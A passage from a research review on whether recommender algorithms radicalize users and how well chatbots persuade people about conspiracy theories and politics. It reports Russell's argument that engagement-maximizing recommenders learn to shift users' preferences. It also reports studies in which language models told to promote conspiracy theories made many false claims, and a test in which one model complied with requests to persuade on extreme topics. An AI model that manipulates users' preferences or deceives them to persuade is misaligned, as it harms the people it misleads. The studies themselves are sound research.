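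In June YouTube banned videos that claim one group's superiority in order to justify discrimination, including those that glorify Nazi ideology. By December it had made more than 30 changes to its recommendations. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports that the time Americans spent watching borderline videos and misinformation recommended from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70% since January.

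The 70% figure does not show whether people found the same videos in other ways. Better evidence on this comes from 2017, when YouTube limited recommendations, comments and sharing for supremacist videos. Their views fell by 80% on average, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. The drop suggests that the site's features, including recommendations, brought in a large part of the audience, since views should have fallen much less if most viewers had been looking for these particular videos. YouTube did not separate the effect of recommendations from that of the other limits, and some viewers may have switched to similar videos that it had not restricted. The drop in views also does not necessarily mean that fewer people were radicalized.

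The changes make it hard to test Tufekci's claim about the system she used. Researchers cannot send new test accounts through the YouTube of 2016, and they have no full record of what it recommended. Even the early audits came too late, since Ribeiro and colleagues recorded recommendations from May 2019 and Ledwich and Zaitsev studied the algorithm of late 2019. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* quotes a later study of real users, which found little sign of rabbit holes, "possibly due to" the 2019 changes. Someone who radicalized in 2016 may have used a quite different recommender. YouTube could investigate this if it has kept its old logs, but outsiders have to rely on saved viewing histories and comments.

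### Changing people to make them predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a bolder claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a system that maximizes clicks does better by changing what people like than by showing them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on, so the system would get more clicks by making people more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

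An invented example shows when this would increase clicks. Suppose a man with varied interests clicks on half of what a system shows him. If the system instead showed him 20 items about a single cause, he would click on only 30% of them, but he would become so absorbed in the cause that he clicked on 80% of later items about it. A system trained to maximize only the next click would never do this, because 30% is less than 50%. Over 100 items, however, this approach brings 70 clicks instead of 50, and it moves ahead after about 34 items. A system trained to maximize clicks over a long period could therefore learn by trial and error to change him, without any representation of politics or of its effect on him.

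In Russell's account, the system increases its reward by changing people's tastes, so better optimization would make the problem worse. Serving people the extreme material they already want requires no change in them. In the restaurant example, tastes do change, but as a side effect of choosing each next dish.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubts that existing ones did. It argues that changing people is hard, and that any gain in predictability would probably be small compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. Introducing someone to a channel they then follow is also not the same as changing what they want. A reply to the post mentions that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning,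 a method that can optimize for later rewards, to decide which notifications to send. That makes some planning ahead plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

Russell's inference that making users more predictable means making them more extreme is also doubtful. A devoted stamp collector is very predictable too. If a recommender is rewarded for making users predictable, it should push them toward any narrow obsession, including many harmless ones.

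Russell later worked with Micah Carroll and two other researchers on a formal model of the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Some recommenders maximized only immediate engagement, and others used reinforcement learning to maximize it over time. Training for long-term engagement gave a recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences.

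The researchers then looked for a way to detect such shifts before a company releases a system. Their method uses records of past behavior to predict how users' preferences are likely to change under a new recommender. It then compares the predicted preferences with two standards they consider safe: the user's original preferences and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. Recommenders penalized for departing from these standards stayed significantly closer to them.

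The model shows that Russell's incentive is real under certain conditions, but not how strong it is on YouTube, because the researchers assumed that users' preferences respond to recommendations. If real people's preferences barely respond, a system with the same incentive will do little to change them. The method also infers preferences from clicks by assuming a rule for how people choose, because nobody can observe preferences directly. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, left out these conditions when it announced that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state".

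Choosing a standard for safe preference change is partly a moral decision. If the standard is a person's original preferences, then a recommender that introduced someone to opera would count as harming her if she came to love it. Using random recommendations as the standard allows for some natural change, but no one has lived with a random feed, and it isn't obvious that the tastes it produced would be more truly the user's own.

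In these models, "preferences" are narrower than values. They are tastes for content, which the system infers from what people click on. A man who starts clicking on every video about immigration has changed his preferences in this sense, but he may still have the same view of how immigrants should be treated.

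## Tests of recommendation against self-selection, 2020 to 2026

In the model by Carroll, Russell and their co-authors, simulated users changed their tastes because the researchers assumed they would. In 2021 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a study of real users, based on the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans, on and off YouTube, from January 2016 to December 2019. Most of the news these people watched on YouTube came from mainstream and largely centrist channels. Viewers of far-right channels were more engaged than average, but they remained a small and stable share of the news audience.

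CSS Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, reports that some individuals did radicalize. But the study found little evidence that recommendations pushed viewers toward radical videos, because people's viewing on YouTube was consistent with what they consumed elsewhere. As with the panel survey on QAnon, the share could stay stable even if people moved in both directions. A major advantage of the study is that it covers YouTube as it was when Tufekci wrote about it, before the changes of 2019.

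### What people watched

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded both the videos people opened and the recommendations they ignored. Browsing records show only the videos opened. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American adults let a browser extension save the YouTube pages they visited, including the recommendations beside each video. The researchers used existing lists to identify extremist channels, such as former Klan leader David Duke's. They also identified "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. This broad category included Joe Rogan's channel.

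About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Most of these viewers watched very little, while 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. That is about seven people in this sample, so any description of the heaviest viewers is uncertain.

Most viewing of extremist videos looks deliberate. About 85% of views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Nearly half began on a page outside YouTube, only slightly more than for other videos. About 9% followed a visit to a site such as Gab or 4chan, a large share given how few people use those sites.

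Many of the participants in Chen and colleagues' study had also answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey. The researchers estimated that a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism in 2018 would watch about five seconds of extremist video a week in 2020, and one with the highest score 51 minutes. Because the survey measured the attitude before the viewing, this is better evidence of self-selection than a single survey could give. But YouTube may have helped to form the attitude before 2018.

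To count rabbit holes, the researchers added four conditions one at a time.

| Condition | Share of participants | Share of video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The video's channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The participant subscribed to no channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

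Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. The same share of American adults would be more than two million people in about five months, and Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Viewing totals also understate how much recommendations mattered to newcomers. People who subscribed to no extremist channel accounted for only 15% of the views, but they saw 55% of the recommendations for extremist videos and made about half of the clicks on those recommendations.

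### What YouTube offered

Automated accounts can test what YouTube recommends to someone who accepts every suggestion. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. It then started from one of those videos and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for up to 20 steps.

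YouTube soon adapted to the accounts' politics. The first video on the home page was very right-wing about 65% of the time for the very-right accounts, and very left-wing 58% of the time for the very-left ones. Videos further along the trail were hardly more partisan. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average for very-right accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

A growing share of the recommendations did come from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. The list of 4,150 channels includes QAnon and white identitarian channels, but also religious conservatives and socialists. These channels never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet about a third of all accounts, and up to 40% of the very-right accounts, encountered at least one. Small chances add up over many recommendations. An account that follows 20 recommendations, each with a 2% chance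 of leading to a listed channel, has about a one in three chance of reaching at least one.

The pages that Chen and colleagues saved listed about 18 recommendations each, so at the same 2% rate, a person watching the same 20 videos would see about seven problematic suggestions. She could decline them all and never watch a problematic video. In training, the accounts had also watched only political videos of one leaning, while mainstream news and channels outside the study's three categories made up about 97% of what Chen's participants watched. YouTube's recommendations can therefore lead to extreme material, as Haroon and colleagues found, even if few people follow them.

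This difference may also explain why reviews of the research sound more alarming than the viewing data. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender in pathways to it. In one of them, users could get from a counter-extremism video to an extremist one in two clicks. That is a good reason to fix the recommendations, but it doesn't show how many viewers follow that path.

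Someone who declines every extreme recommendation may still end up with a more extreme feed because of other people's clicks. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which hundreds of people chose articles from a ranked list. Each click moved an article up the list for later participants. In one version, "highlighting" an article, which works like sharing it, counted far more than clicking, and the ranking depended on the reader's politics. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so the articles they liked rose, and readers with more moderate views then clicked on them too. This resembles what Facebook's employees had found about hyperactive users. The experiment measured what people read but not whether they came to agree with it.

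### One viewing history and four bots

Neither viewing records nor automated audits alone can separate a recommender's effect from a user's preferences. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two by combining both methods. They had logged-in bots replay viewing histories from a panel of Americans who had let a company track their desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022.

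Suppose one of these histories belongs to a woman who watches a lot of far-right commentary. Four bots, each with its own account, watch the first 60 videos in her history, so YouTube has the same information about each account. One bot then watches her next 60 videos exactly as she did. The other three ignore her choices. One always plays the top "up next" video, another picks at random from the list beside the video, and the last picks at random from the home page.

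The researchers gave every video a partisan score, where zero is the center and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. If the woman's later videos average 0.15 and the "up next" bot's average 0.05, the researchers call the gap of 0.10 her preference. If the bot's average were higher than hers, they would conclude that YouTube was pushing people like her further right.

The experiment used the histories of 125 users, most of them consumers of far-right content. For centrist users, the bots' viewing differed little from the user's own. For heavy viewers of far-right channels, the bots that blindly followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were, on average, noticeably less partisan than those the user had watched, and the gap was larger for users who had watched more far-right videos.

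In a second experiment, bots that had copied the viewing histories of far-right users switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos stopped appearing in the list beside the video after roughly 30 centrist ones. A few still appeared on the home page after 90, so someone trying to give up this material would keep coming across it for a while.

These results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes. They also don't cover phones, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

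More basically, the experiment doesn't show what the woman would have watched without any recommendations. It compares a bot that accepts every recommendation with her real history, which presumably includes videos she watched because YouTube recommended them. If YouTube had introduced her to her favorite channel in 2018, her later visits to it would count entirely as her preference. The averages can also hide an extreme video, because a list that contains one along with 17 harmless videos is moderate on average, yet a viewer who wants the extreme video will find it there.

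### Twenty-three minutes of video

The studies so far concern what people watch. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total.

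In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, and three did for others. The average session lasted 23 minutes. The researchers surveyed everyone's opinions about a week before the session and again right after it.

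The more slanted lists changed what people chose but barely affected their opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right. Moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

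The two versions of the system differed by only one recommendation in four, though Liu and colleagues describe the slanted one as dramatically more slanted than YouTube's own. Liberals with the slanted lists picked liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, or a quarter of a video over four choices, and for conservatives the difference was about half a video. One would expect two groups that watched nearly the same videos to finish with nearly the same opinions.

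The fourth experiment partly answers this objection. Participants could not choose their videos and watched a fixed sequence about the minimum wage, which either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. Moderates shifted somewhat toward whichever side their videos took, so the videos could persuade people, but the increasingly extreme sequence did not move opinions detectably more than the constant one.

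Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of exposure or on a small, susceptible group, but their results count against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalizes large numbers of ordinary viewers. They also cite a similar result from an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges toward balanced news changed what people watched but not their attitudes.

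### Turning the algorithm off

The largest tests of a real feed took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both services, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. According to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the services less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Other Meta studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

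Some of the criticism, including a commentary in *Science* titled "Independence by permission," concerned Meta's role in the research. A company can also change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. If Meta had toned down its ranked feed for the election, the experiment would have compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of the ranked one.

Even if Meta had behaved perfectly, the experiment could have missed lasting effects of the ranked feed. Users had already been seeing that feed, many of them presumably for years. If it had changed their opinions early on, removing it for the length of a study would not necessarily change them back. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether did find some political effects. Leaving reduced polarization in a 2018 experiment, and in another during the 2020 election it reduced reported support for Trump,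 although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Reordering posts can affect people's feelings within a short time if it targets the right posts. In 2025 Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange users' feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. They moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up for some users and down for others. According to D'Ignazi and colleagues' summary, moving the posts up increased affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters, and moving them down reduced it. The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment did not measure the effect of X's own ranking.

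### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023. At the time, X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. The researchers recruited active American users, asked which feed they had been using, and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. They paid participants a few dollars to stay on the assigned feed, and about 85% reported mostly doing so. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

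Three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, and about half of these had to give it up, as in the Meta experiment. About half of the remaining quarter switched to the ranked feed, so the study could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
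| Prioritize issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have an unfavorable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of conservatism on these questions to about the 55th. Turning the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, although that part of the experiment had three times as many people. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how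 much they disliked the other party.

To compare the algorithm's ranked feed with the chronological one, the researchers had 784 participants save the first 100 posts in each. On average, the number of conservative posts rose from 15 in the chronological feed to about 17 in the ranked feed, while liberal posts rose only from 32 to 33. The mix of sources changed more. Posts from news organizations fell from 27 to 11, and posts from political activists rose from about 22 to 27.

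People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists, which affected their chronological feeds too, because those consist of posts from the accounts a user follows. At the end of the study, 599 participants saved posts from both feeds. Among those who had started with a chronological feed, the ones who spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than the ones who did not switch. People who gave up the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so turning it off did not give them the feed they would have had if they had never used it.

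A hypothetical example shows how this affects the interpretation of the earlier null results. Suppose a ranked feed moves every user five points to the right in their first two months, mostly through the accounts they start to follow, and then has no further effect. Years later, researchers take the feed away from half of the users. Both halves have already moved five points and still follow the same accounts, so the experiment finds no difference between them, even though the feed changed everyone's opinions. The Meta results show that a ranked feed was not needed to keep people's opinions where they were in 2020, but they can't show how those opinions formed.

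The same mechanism makes it hard to separate preference from influence in the YouTube studies. Chen and colleagues reasonably treated a subscription as a sign that someone wanted a channel. But if that person would not have found the channel without a recommendation, the subscription is partly a result of the recommender's influence, and so is every video they later watch because they subscribed. A record of their viewing would show only that a regular subscriber chose those videos, not that a recommendation had led to the subscription.

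There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. The effect of turning the algorithm on was measured in about 1,200 people, and the researchers could see which accounts they followed for fewer than half of them. The people who started on the chronological feed had also deliberately chosen it. They were somewhat older and better educated than those who started on the algorithmic feed, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may also differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

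No one in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence of its effect is inferred from two different groups. A more direct test would give chronological users the ranked feed for seven weeks, switch them back, and ask about their views a few months later. New follows probably don't explain the whole effect. The share of people with an unfavorable view of Ukraine's president rose by more than 7 percentage points, but the share following any conservative account rose by less than 4. Seeing fewer posts from news organizations may also have contributed.

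Mainly Republicans and independents seem to have shifted, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm may therefore have strengthened leanings that people already had. The opinions that shifted were about current events and priorities, and people can change these without changing their values.

The result may not apply to other services, or even to X in other years. A year after the experiment, X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. Shortly after the 2024 election, Morosini, Cen and colleagues set up 1,120 accounts on X, each run by a language model with an assigned background and politics (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). The ranked feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. The tilt toward conservative content was still there, but we don't know whether it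 was still changing anyone's mind.

### A year of watching YouTube

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) come closer to measuring radicalization itself in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether respondents would support groups that break the law or use violence for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. Each person answered about two issues, and the researchers used whichever showed the larger move toward extremism. They classed 158 people as having become substantially more extreme.

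Choosing the larger of two changes exaggerates how much people moved. Someone who went up a point on abortion and down a point on immigration would count as a point more extreme. Some of the 158 probably did change their views, but others may have just answered a little differently the second time.

Only 52 of them had usable YouTube histories, compared with 286 of the people whose views had stayed about the same. Over the year, the 52 watched videos with 7% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than the other group did. But the angry language in what they watched fell by 31% from the first quarter of the year to the last, while it rose by 11% in the other group, which is the opposite of what a rabbit hole should produce.

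About 70% of the channels they watched unusually heavily were news and politics channels, including well-known ones such as CNN, Fox, MSNBC and Ben Shapiro's show. The heavily watched channels used about 40% more angry language than the channels they watched less heavily, some of which showed clips of people falling over. Some of that difference comes from comparing news with comedy.

Chandio and Nithyanand also examined which came first, channels making angrier videos or people watching them. Among the people who became more extreme, a rise in either helped to predict a rise in the other about three days later. They interpret this as a sign of a feedback loop, but acknowledge that such timing does not prove causation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, led channels to make angrier videos and also led people to watch angrier videos. The study also did not record what YouTube had recommended,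 so it cannot show how the 52 people found their videos.

### Rare cases, years of exposure and violence

Nearly all the experiments dealt with ordinary American politics. Liu and colleagues avoided white nationalism, pro-ISIS videos and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons, and there is little other experimental evidence. Wolfowicz and colleagues extracted only 12 estimates of the effect of potentially radicalizing media from experiments, compared with 110 from observational studies.

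Rare, severe effects can also be hidden in an average. Suppose X's ranked feed made one user in a thousand come to support political violence and did not affect anyone else. About 600 people switched to that feed in the experiment, so probably none or only one of them would change in this way, and the average would hardly move. On a service with 100 million users, 100,000 people would. Studies of this size can therefore detect a slight change in many people much more easily than a drastic change in a few, although most worries about radicalization are about those few.

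The effect of years of exposure is also uncertain. The X figures suggest that the effect levels off, since people who had used the ranked feed throughout held much the same views as those who had just spent seven weeks on it. If a shift of 0.12 standard deviations instead repeated every seven weeks, it would add up to almost 0.9 in a year. The comparison is weak because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds. It also may not apply to teenagers who grow up with a ranked feed and have no earlier opinions to shift.

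None of these studies tracked whether people committed violence, though Chandio and Nithyanand asked about willingness to support it. Attacks are so rare that even a panel of 300,000 would probably contain no attackers. With YouTube's old logs, researchers could instead start with convicted attackers and compare the videos YouTube had recommended to them with those it had recommended to peaceful people of similar age and viewing habits.

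## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Controlled experiments are easier to run on a chatbot than on a social media feed. Researchers can tell the chatbot what to argue for, randomly assign people to discuss that subject or another one, and record every word. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran such an experiment on people who believed in conspiracy theories, who many psychologists thought could hardly be swayed by evidence.

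### Arguing with believers

American volunteers described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, summarized each description in one sentence, and the volunteer rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only the volunteers who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50, which left 2,190 people in two experiments.

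Each participant then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model received the person's reasons and rating, with instructions to talk them out of the theory. The control group discussed American health care, firefighters, or cats and dogs with the same model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. About 27% of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference in belief between the groups was 12.3 points. People who had called the theory extremely important to their worldview changed their belief less, by about 6 points.

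Two months later, belief among the first experiment's participants had not recovered. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect would still be 12.7 points. Participants had also become less confident in other conspiracy theories the model never mentioned.

In 2026, *Science* issued a warning about the article it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the public dataset contained extra rows from a coding error and that the analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and approximate size, but the journal was still checking them when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had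 reproduced the finding in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The basic effect therefore looks sound, though the exact figures may change.

It is less clear how closely the participants resembled committed conspiracy theorists. In the first experiment, 72% of the people who completed the opening questions counted as believers, so they can't all have been on the fringe. One expert in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024) pointed to a study that followed Australians and New Zealanders for seven months and found that some people drift in and out of such beliefs. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people active in conspiracy groups. Many of the participants may have been more like QAnon's fence-sitters than its bakers.

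The experiment closest to QAnon's subject matter is reported by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Its participants were 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election or made similar claims. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in these claims more than a control conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the firmest deniers, although they also had the most confidence to lose.

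### Which ingredients mattered

The chatbot in the 2024 experiments was polite, patient and well informed, and any of these qualities might have explained why it persuaded people. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed them one at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell about as much when the researchers instructed the model to inform people instead of persuading them, presented the exchange as a debate, or warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. When they instructed it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the model still described the theory as false and used more stories and appeals to empathy.

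Each of these comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of more than half the standard effect, so warmth or apparent neutrality may still contribute. In a second experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, a single message written for each participant achieved most of the effect of a full conversation. It lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a control conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that a human with the same evidence to hand might do about as well, but few people could produce that evidence on demand for whatever theory a stranger named.

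Participants whose friends and family mostly shared the belief still moved about 7 points more than the control group. Participants who had already heard counterarguments and thought them weak moved less than others. That is some reason to expect a smaller effect on QAnon's most active followers, who had spent years preparing answers to objections.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

A program that can find the best evidence against a false belief might be just as good at making a case for it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The instructions allowed the models to lie, except in the version that required accuracy.

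| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
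| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial. However, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more in that case, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

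Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracies by roughly two thirds and hardly affected its debunking. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was still fairly persuasive, because it could choose true facts that sounded suspicious and leave out the context. People did the same long before chatbots; for example, the civilian deaths that moved Roshonara Choudhry were real.

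After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, then had it rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government used chemtrails to control behavior, 99% sure after the first conversation and 10% sure after the second. A person whose confidence changes this much in one sitting probably has not based many life decisions on the belief.

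The conditions for this correction were close to ideal, because it came within minutes and included an admission of deceit. Someone deceived outside an experiment might wait months for a correction or never get one. Because the researchers were obliged to correct the deception, their experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. Before and after talking to the newer models, participants wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. Debunking reduced the proportion who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points. This matters because a participatory movement like QAnon needs followers who will spread the doctrine as well as people who privately suspect it is true.

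### Political opinions

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject for persuasion because most of them are false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested ordinary political questions on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average model version moved opinion 9.4 points toward the position it argued for.

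Extra training made a large difference. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Size mattered less, as ten times as much computing power in training was associated with only 1.6 extra points.

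The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws out the other person's own experiences, both did worse than the plain request.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions details such as age, gender and party, but this personalization added less than half a point on average. The result is reassuring for anyone who worries that a chatbot could exploit a psychological profile. It doesn't fully test what Lavie-Driver and van der Linden fear, because even models without a profile could respond to what people typed. Knowing someone's age and party is also very different from knowing what Faisal learned about Alex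 over months of evening conversations.

Models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of true ones.

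### Debaters, canvassers and the months afterward

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

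Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

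The study also measured one real act, which required a small sacrifice rather than just moving a slider. Participants could give part of an unexpected £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of them answered again about political issues, and the AI's effect among them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

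Opinions about policy therefore seem to drift back, while the fall in conspiracy belief lasted for two months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing about taxes and immigration from other people, which pulls their opinions back, but seldom hear anything new about the moon landing. A person who has learned why a piece of evidence is wrong may also find it hard to believe it again. But the studies used different models, questions and intervals, and nobody has followed both kinds of belief in the same people.

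### Whether a model will try

All of these effects depend on whether a model will argue for what it is told to. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measures this separately, with a test introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* explains that the researchers instruct one model to persuade a user on a given topic, while another program plays the user and a third judges whether the messages contain an attempt to persuade. Because no human takes part, the test can cover topics on which it would be wrong to try to persuade volunteers.

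In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, and the researchers did not need any trick to get around its safeguards.

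A model that refuses requests on one subject may comply on another. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to, Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.2 in 21%. A company's safeguards also cannot stop someone who runs a different model, and anyone can download the small model that matched GPT-4o after extra training.

A high score on FAR.AI's test also doesn't mean that a model would radicalize anyone. The user is played by a program, which, unlike a real person, has no family to consult and no prison sentence to fear, and the test doesn't measure how often this simulated user is persuaded. The experiments on real people covered conspiracy theories and ordinary politics, and a chatbot's success at changing views on a tax is a poor guide to whether it could persuade someone to support a massacre.

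### Points on a scale

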